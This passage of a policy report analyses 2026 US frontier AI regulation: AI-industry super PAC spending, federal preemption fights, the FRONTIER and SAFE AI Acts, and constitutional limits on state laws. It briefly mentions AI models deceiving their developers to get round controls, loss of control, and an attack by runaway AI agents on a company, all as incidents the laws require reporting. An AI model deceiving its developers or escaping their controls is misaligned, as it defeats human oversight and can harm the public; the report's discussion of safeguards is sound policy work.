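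| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won, as Evans lost |

Leading the Future spent more backing Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Stan notes that on election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voters who are angry about data centres may not distinguish much between the industry's different causes, even though electricity bills and water are very different issues from biological weapons.

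Leading the Future put most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election into safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Backing likely winners is an easy way to get a good win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The money is not necessarily wasted, because a legislator who wins easily may still be grateful for the help, but these victories are not evidence that the committee can win elections.

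Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First had less money and spent most of it backing Bores, so the year was not a triumph for it either, despite its wins in Nebraska and Colorado.

### Whether other legislators were afraid

The spending against Bores was probably meant mainly to influence other candidates. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on federal law, and that the super PACs were mostly sending a message to other candidates. Bores had warned that the spending would deter legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future's message was that anyone who led a push for regulation without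 the industry would become a target. Public First's message was that such a person would have wealthy supporters.

The vote on SB 315 in Illinois is evidence that the threat does not work generally. Think Big had spent about $2.6 million on two candidates in the state's congressional primaries in March, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, and Meta had a committee for the state. By then the attack on Bores was national news. The state's legislators still passed the bill almost unanimously. They would probably not have done so if they had expected to be punished for their votes.

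But the Illinois votes are a weaker test of the super PACs' influence than they seem, because voting for SB 315 was not very politically risky. Anthropic and OpenAI had both come to support state laws of this kind, and Leading the Future had accepted the milder RAISE Act after opposing Bores's original. A better test would be a bill that let officials block a model's release, which the large developers would fight. No such bill reached a final vote in these states in 2026. Fear of the super PACs may be one reason. Another is the veto of SB 1047, which came almost a year before Leading the Future existed.

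It is similarly unclear whether the super PAC's money influenced Governor Hochul's decision to weaken RAISE in December 2025, four months after the group launched. She may have worried about the money, but she had other reasons too. So the evidence suggests that the threat of election spending does not deter legislators enough to stop moderate disclosure laws, but it leaves open whether they have been quietly asking for weaker rules.

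### Raising the issue's profile

The clearest effect of the campaign against Bores was publicity. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and it made him, a state assemblyman, a nationally known advocate of regulation. The campaign also brought in money for the other side, as Larsen said he got involved because of what he called OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates.

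This effect has limits too. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had gained more in importance to voters than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. Jobs, children and data centres probably account for much of voters' interest in AI. Advertisements about Bores that focused on deportations also did not teach voters what a critical safety incident is.

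### Is the objection only to a patchwork?

Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation and that Congress should take the lead. After Bores lost, Vlasto promised to keep backing candidates who favour a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". This is a respectable position, because fifty versions of the same law would cost money without making anybody safer.

Critics answer that there is no federal framework, so a campaign against state laws is in practice a campaign against the only existing rules. White's tracker describes the network's purpose as heading off stricter regulation, chiefly through a federal law that would override stronger state ones. The money spent against Bores supports the critics. In Congress he could not have added another state law to the patchwork. He would have worked on the national rules that the group says it wants, and he had promised to bring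 his approach with him. Leading the Future could reply that he would have voted to let states go further than the federal rules, but that would mean it objects to how strict the rules may become as well as to how many governments write them.

Public First's motives deserve the same suspicion. According to White's tracker, critics accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business, and a company that already publishes safety frameworks loses little when the law requires its rivals to do the same. That would explain some of the donations, but it wouldn't mean the laws are bad.

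Three state laws are on the books, and all stay in place if Congress does nothing, so Leading the Future needs legislators who will act. Rogelberg writes that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First. That would be right if the states were also waiting to act.

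## Federal attempts to override state rules and to write a national one

Congress took up frontier AI before any state legislature did. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. That September Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, the two senators who had led the hearing, published a framework that would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that autumn, where executives, researchers and union leaders advised senators.

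Little came of these efforts. The licensing plan never came to a vote. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in research spending but left any rules on frontier risk to congressional committees. A group led by Mitt Romney introduced a bill on extreme AI risks in December 2024, with only days left in the session. Lumiere (2026), in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, cites a Brennan Center count of more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, none of which became law. A few AI measures passed inside larger acts, but none imposed a safety duty on frontier developers.

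When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the forums were over and no federal frontier bill was close to passing. Blumenthal and Hawley tried again on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their new bill would have set up an evaluation programme at the Energy Department and barred developers from deploying an advanced system until they had met its requirements, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). That is stricter than anything in SB 53. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) says the programme is meant to give Congress the data it needs for later oversight, so even this bill put off permanent rules.

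### Overriding the states without a replacement

By then Republican leaders were more interested in stopping state laws than in writing federal ones. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to deploy. It put no duties on developers in exchange.

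Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn soon abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was, because once the compromise had collapsed, senators who had wanted a moratorium, including Cruz, also voted to drop it. A moratorium would have left California unable to enforce SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

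In November 2025 House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Trump backed them publicly. They gave up in early December, after objections from both parties and from the 280 state lawmakers who had signed a letter against preemption.

Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of a $42 billion broadband programme. The order told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. It also told Trump's advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules, sparing those on child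 safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but not those on catastrophic risk.

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. In July 2026 members of Congress were still drafting a clause to preempt all three, which suggests that no court had struck them down.

A suit would have been difficult because Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that state laws could conflict with. The task force would have had to argue instead that the laws burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak. The second argument has some merit, since SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information. But Anthropic had supported SB 53 and OpenAI had come to accept state laws like it, so the government would have been defending companies from rules they had already accepted.

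The threat to states' funding did not stop the largest states either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following spring. Utah backed down, but the White House had lobbied its legislature directly against the bill.

### The turn to a federal replacement

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. It had seven parts, including child protection, copyright and free speech, and asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI. It did not propose a new regulator or safety duties for frontier developers. The same month Blackburn released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would have limited state regulation of AI development but kept some state powers over consumer protection, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to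 preempt states*.

Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill with him when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Lori Trahan then joined him, and Bullock reports that she attributed her decision to the model's hacking abilities. On 4 June they released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium with no federal duties attached, accepted mandatory frameworks, audits and fines, and Trahan accepted a three-year freeze on state laws about model development. Neither had the support of their party's leadership.

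The draft would have made CAISI the regulator. The centre would have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, and the Commerce Department could have written minimum standards for the companies' frameworks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the centre's authorised funding as $100 million a year for three years, and Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts its existing appropriation at $15 million. Congress would still have had to appropriate the authorised money separately. CAISI's authorities would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call, so they would have come up for renewal at about the same time as the freeze on state laws.

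The states would have lost the power to write these rules but kept some of the power to enforce them. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive the companies' confidential reports, and could have sued under the federal law. Trahan's office said this would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

Much of the opposition concerned how many state laws the freeze covered. Bullock thought that trading the three frontier laws for a federal version would have been a reasonable compromise, and that most of the AI safety community would then have supported the bill or stayed neutral. But the draft overrode any law "specifically regulating" model development, a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses, and he doubted that a court would limit the phrase to those three laws. Trahan's own office confirmed that the draft went further, listing among the laws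 it would override a California law that requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, after seven weeks of feedback on the June draft. It keeps only the draft's frontier safety parts and narrows preemption to match. States could not impose new duties concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the clause targets. This is close to the exchange Bullock had proposed. But the summary mentions no expiry date, whereas the June draft would have let states resume regulating after three years.

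The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers of requirements for AI developers. Every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer must also write and follow a framework and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which reports every six months on whether the company's precautions are good enough.

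A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This partly addresses the trade associations' complaint about SB 53's revenue threshold, because a well-funded laboratory with few customers would need only about $17 million a year in revenue to qualify. The very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

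Unlike any state law, the bill also sets a standard for judging whether precautions are adequate. They must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard could be lenient. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, so an assessor who applied the test literally could approve a model with that risk and $2 billion in expected benefits.

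The Secretary of Commerce would gain the power to block a model, which California would have had if Newsom had not vetoed SB 1047. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

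The bill would also restrict the federal government, because it makes such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The orders would have to state criteria for lifting the controls, which Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did not do. Officials could perhaps still avoid the clause by citing a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which is one of the grounds Lutnick gave.

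As in the June draft, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But they would normally have to notify the US attorney general first, and if he sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until his was finished. A federal government that disliked a state's lawsuit could therefore halt it by filing a weak one of its own.

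### What Congress took from the state laws

Bullock found that some of the June draft's transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53, and a good deal of that wording survives in the FRONTIER Act:

| Provision in the FRONTIER Act | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | SB 53, shared by all three states |
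| A duty to write, publish and comply with a safety framework | SB 53 |
| A published justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework | SB 53 |
| Deceiving the developer to get round its controls, as a reportable incident | SB 53 |
| A yearly compliance audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer | Illinois SB 315 |
| Registration of large developers with the regulator | New York and Illinois |

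The 10^26 threshold also appears in all three state laws, but it came from Biden's order.

Congress changed the definition of an incident. SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. The June draft dropped the harm requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it also left out deception. The FRONTIER Act restores deception and still requires no injury for theft or loss of control. Under this definition, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, and California's emergency office could not have cited the lack of casualties to decide otherwise.

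SB 53 and the Illinois act protect whistleblowers, and the June draft included weaker protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

Other House members proposed narrower measures. A bill of 25 June would have required frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The same day, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, another group proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

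The FRONTIER Act made less progress than the CAISI bill. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's Democratic sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

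### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says Senate negotiators were meanwhile considering a draft that would have required developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. No state had managed to enact such a duty. The draft would have let the government block the release of an unsafe model and let the company challenge that decision in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws.

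This resembles SB 1047 much more than SB 53, though nobody has shown that the senators copied it. OpenAI told Wiener in 2024 that such matters belonged to the federal government, which two years later was considering much the same rule. The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who together could get a bill to a vote. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a committee session to concentrate on child safety. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text.

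By August, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI (2026). Anthropic also wrote a bill, which it circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that outside evaluators would have needed no licence under the bill, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. On both points the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which licenses evaluators and lets the Secretary act before a judge is involved. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, although the company had backed SB 53 and helped to finance Public First. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

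The same month, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework attracted less attention than the Thune talks, but the elections have since made it more important because she is in line to lead the committee when Democrats take over the Senate.

### November: from ceiling to floor

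After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. In July she had praised the original version for giving developers "a single, clear national standard".

On 19 November three House members released an outline of another bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican partner, Celeste Maloy of Utah, said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

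The election was only part of the reason for this. Safety groups had been demanding a federal floor since June, and the summer's break-ins, which Jacobs mentioned when she presented the outline, had made a weak federal ceiling harder to defend. But Trahan also had less reason to accept preemption once her party was about to control the agenda.

The main proposals since 2025 differ in what they would let states do:

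| Proposal | Duties on developers | Who would enforce it | Floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May to July 2025 | None | Nobody, as there was nothing to enforce | Ceiling on nearly all state AI laws, for ten years and later five |
| White House framework, March 2026 | None specific to frontier safety | Existing agencies | Ceiling on state rules about AI development |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents, pass audits twice a year | CAISI, with federal and state attorneys general | Ceiling on state rules about model development, for three years |
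| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Much the same, in three tiers, and obey emergency orders | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, with federal and state attorneys general | Ceiling on frontier safety rules in July, floor in the November revision |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | The federal government, which could block releases | Ceiling |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Outside evaluation by unlicensed evaluators | The federal government, through a court | Ceiling on some state laws |
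| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks | The federal government, with civil penalties and emergency powers | Floor |

Congress had enacted none of these by early December. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Don Beyer, the third sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said in November that he and his colleagues were still collecting advice on its text.

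Democrats in the new Congress will be able to pass a national minimum standard if they stay united and win enough Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. His administration has asked for a federal limit on state rules since 2025, and in September he said he would not support calls for guardrails. Congress would be the obstacle to such a limit, because it would need votes from Democrats, who no longer have to offer them. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, before the new Congress meets.

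## Arguments for and against leaving these rules to states

When the new Congress returns to frontier AI in 2027, it will have to decide whether to leave stronger state laws in place. That decision should depend partly on how well states can do this work, which ranges from punishing a company for breaking its published promises to judging whether a model is safe to release. The first requires lawyers, and the second requires scientists, secure laboratories and sometimes access to secret information.

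### Expertise and national security

OpenAI and Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw weapons risks as a national security matter. Bullock develops this argument further, although he considers the state laws an important foundation. He thinks AI may need serious regulation within a few years, and that only the federal government has the experts, money and constitutional role for complex national security work. He wants Washington to start building a competent regulator now because nobody can do it in a few months.

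States would have difficulty judging whether a model's answers would help somebody make a biological weapon. An official would have to know which steps in making a pathogen defeat most amateurs. Governments keep much of that information classified, and few state employees are cleared to read it.

Bullock also doubts that states can run a complicated programme. The Illinois act requires competent auditors but gives no agency explicit power to write rules defining competence. Since developers pay the auditors, he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to make it write a better one.

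However, most of what the state laws require takes less expertise than this. To check whether a company ran the tests it promised, an attorney general needs the company's records, which aren't classified. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The federal advantage is also partly theoretical while the government's testing centre is short of money and has no permanent head. Bullock admits that his case assumes the Commerce Department would do a decent job, and that Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety. He would create the federal powers anyway, so that they exist when officials want to use them.

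Federal expertise is a good reason to have Washington judge whether models are safe, but a poor reason to stop a state from punishing a company that lies about its tests.

### What a patchwork costs

In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño argues that a regulatory patchwork has proved "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" for other digital technologies. This argument holds only if state laws differ, the differences make companies repeat work, and the repeated work costs more than the extra laws are worth.

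The first assumption mostly fails for the three frontier laws, which share most of their wording. Crowell & Moring advises developers to build one compliance programme for all three states and to plan for the shortest deadline. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

A company needs only one compliance programme because meeting the strictest state rule also satisfies the others. For example, a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. One programme would not be enough if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret, but Crowell & Moring identifies no such conflict.

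Evidence on cost is thin, and Jung gives no figure for what the frontier laws cost a developer. For a rough sense of scale, the Commerce Department estimated that Biden's proposed quarterly reports would take each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year. If each state law took three times as long and a company could reuse nothing, the three together would take about 3,000 hours a year, the work of one or two employees. The Illinois audit and lawyers' fees will add to the cost. A single false statement about catastrophic risk, on a website that people in all three states can read, might also break all three laws and cost a large developer up to $3 million in penalties for a first violation.

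The patchwork argument is more convincing about future rules than about current ones, because New York's new office can write regulations that other states don't follow, and the next state to legislate may not copy California. The argument is also more convincing about other kinds of AI law. CSIS notes that states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on a wide range of subjects. A small company that uses AI to screen job applicants in ten states could face a real burden from such laws, but overriding the frontier laws would not reduce it.

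### One state's rule for the whole country

The more uniform the three states' laws are, the more they resemble a national law passed by only three legislatures. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says they could become a "de facto" national standard, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University expects many frontier companies to comply with the strictest common standard. People in other states, such as Texas, use these companies' models but could not vote for the legislators who passed the laws.

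This objection is weak against a duty to publish, since people in other states lose nothing when OpenAI posts a safety framework, and they can read it too. It is much stronger against an order to stop work. Florida's Republican attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe, according to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026). A company can't stop developing a model in Florida alone, so one state's court could decide for everyone.

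Weak state rules, like strict ones, affect people in other states. If California required nothing of its developers, people in Texas would still be exposed to models trained in San Francisco. Congress can set rules for the whole country whenever it can agree on them.

California's standards for car exhaust are the best-known example of a state rule spreading. The state set the country's first tailpipe limits in 1966 because of smog in Los Angeles. The next year Congress overrode state standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver, and in 1977 it allowed other states to adopt California's standards if they copied them exactly. More than a dozen did, and federal regulators later followed California on several limits.

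The history of car emissions rules shows that one large state can change how an entire industry operates. Congress allowed only one stricter alternative to the federal standard, so carmakers never had to meet more than two standards. Congress could do the same for frontier AI by letting states copy a single approved state law.

The comparison with California's car emissions rules fails on measurement, though. The state's air regulator employs engineers who test cars against limits in grams per mile. Nobody has a comparable unit for the danger of an AI model, and no state has a laboratory that could apply one. The legal position also differs. California's car rules need a federal waiver, and in June 2025 Congress and Trump cancelled the one for the state's plan to end sales of new petrol cars. SB 53 needs no waiver unless Congress passes a law that preempts it.

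### States as laboratories

In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". CSIS applies this idea to frontier AI, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* calls California the "test bed" for governing these models. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says a trial might help because governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed if they wait for better evidence. California's SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence.

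State experiments teach the most when the states try different things and the results are public. The three laws are nearly alike and bind the same few companies, so if OpenAI has fewer incidents in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether California's law or New York's was responsible. Catastrophes are also so rare that a year without one proves little, and companies report their incidents in confidence. The laws' similarity helps supporters answer the complaint that state rules create a patchwork, but it weakens their argument for states as experiments because it leaves less to learn from comparing them.

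Brandeis was also writing about an Oklahoma law on selling ice, and if that experiment failed, Oklahomans would pay more for ice. A failed experiment in model safety could hurt people anywhere, although having no rules carries the same risk.

Congress can still learn from state laws whether particular definitions and procedures work. California took only seven months to find that its definition of a critical safety incident might not cover an attack by runaway AI agents on a real company. *Trust but Verify* therefore recommends that the state ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation. The Illinois audits will show whether enough qualified auditors exist.

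Congress can also use the failure of the strictest state bills to judge what legislators and governors will accept. Their failure doesn't show whether such rules would have improved safety, because SB 1047 never took effect.

### Whether several enforcers are harder to switch off

States can act while Congress is stuck, and a president has trouble undoing their laws. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Events since Trump's December 2025 order give this some support. Jung found that by late June 2026, only the Justice Department had met its deadline under the order. The Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous state laws, so the Federal Communications Commission could not begin considering a disclosure standard meant to override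 them. Crowell & Moring says it is unclear whether such a standard would survive in court without authority from Congress.

A related argument is that regulators can be captured, meaning they come to serve the industry they oversee, because their staff deal with the companies every week and may hope to work for them. Trahan's office gave a similar reason for letting state attorneys general enforce her federal bill.

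Suppose that each of three state enforcers had a 30% chance of being captured. If the chances were independent, all three would fail only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The real figure would be higher, because the same companies lobby in all three states and one act of Congress could displace all three laws. A state may also be easier to capture than Washington, since lobbying a state costs less and California depends on the technology industry for jobs and tax revenue. But a developer that wanted to stop publishing its framework would have to escape all three laws, because complying with any one of them puts the document online.

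A lawsuit can stop a single state law quickly, as happened in Colorado. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to block the state's law on bias in automated decisions. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and the same day the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. A court blocked the law completely three days after that, and the legislature replaced it with a milder one. Jung still thinks lawsuits can't defeat state regulation in general, because each one deals with a single law and the challenger must prove that law unconstitutional. The department also had a private company to bring the Colorado case, and Jung expects it to have more trouble when it sues alone.

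### Consumer protection and product safety

States have long protected people from dangerous products and dishonest sellers, and they already have the lawyers, courts and statutes to do so. The California Attorney General relied on that tradition in suing OpenAI, arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's unsafe experiments. If an AI model is a product, states can regulate it under existing legal theory.

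The tradition of state consumer law is less helpful for the most dangerous products. Federal agencies approve new medicines, certify airliners and license nuclear reactors because the testing is difficult and a failure can do harm far from where the product was made. Those reasons apply fairly well to frontier models. State consumer law also mostly takes effect after people have been hurt, so it is poorly suited to preventing a mass-casualty attack.

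But federal approval didn't end the states' role in those fields. In 1984 the Supreme Court let a jury award punitive damages under Oklahoma law for plutonium contamination at a nuclear fuel plant, even though the federal government regulates nuclear safety. A similar division for AI would let a federal agency decide whether a company may release a model, while states punished deception and compensated victims.

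### The dormant commerce clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine is called the dormant commerce clause. Trump told his litigation task force to challenge state AI laws on such grounds.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows confined in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or give up the California market. The producers said this would raise farms' costs by about 9%, but the Court ruled against them. It held that a state law is not invalid merely because it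 has large effects elsewhere, as long as it does not discriminate against outside businesses.

The decision left in place an older balancing test, under which a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of them, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against a moral interest in the treatment of animals. That reasoning would help California less in defending SB 53, since courts are used to weighing costs against public safety.

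A law that requires a company to publish a safety framework should pass this test because it treats developers in San Francisco and Texas alike and costs them little. Even if compliance cost $10 million a year, which is surely an overestimate, that would be 2% of revenue for the smallest company with a framework duty. The Illinois audit is somewhat more vulnerable to challenge because it covers records and offices that are mostly in other states. A state power to block a model's release would be more vulnerable still if the developer could show that it had to withdraw the model from the whole country.

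### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people and companies from compelled speech as well as censorship, and a law that makes a company publish its views on catastrophic risk compels speech. This looked like a secondary problem for SB 53 until November 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on two of the state's climate disclosure laws.

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both California climate disclosure laws, according to Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*. The court treated the two laws differently, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. Because these disclosures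 are facts about a business, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to have a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it.

The court blocked the requirement to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. Those reports must include predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, and opinions on how climate change should affect a company's strategy. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and found that the law probably failed. The decision is preliminary, and the case goes back to the trial court.

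SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. A model's release date, its restrictions and the use of outside testers are facts about a product. A summary of catastrophic risk is a prediction, and looks uncomfortably like the climate reports. The safety framework combines fact and judgement, because it describes how the company protects its weights and how it decides that a capability is too dangerous.

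California would have some good replies. A developer's risk assessment is based largely on tests of its own model, whereas the climate reports asked companies to guess what legislators and customers would do. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. The court suggested that California could encourage voluntary climate disclosure instead, but several AI developers have weakened their voluntary safety promises. If the court struck down only the risk summaries, companies would still have to publish their procedures and follow them. If it struck down the whole framework requirement, the attorney general would have no written promise to enforce under SB 53.

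A better guide may come soon from xAI's challenge to a different California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A trial judge refused to block the law, and California told the Ninth Circuit that public transparency is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI's appeal came before the court on 18 November and that no decision had been published ten days later. Training data is a matter of historical fact, so a loss for California would be a very bad sign for SB 53, while a win would leave the status of risk assessments open.

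The climate ruling also said that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them. By that reasoning, a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous AI model might be easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than a duty to publish a risk assessment, unless a court accepted that releasing a model is itself speech. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener gave up such a ban to get a law past the governor, and the disclosure duties that replaced it may be more vulnerable to a challenge.
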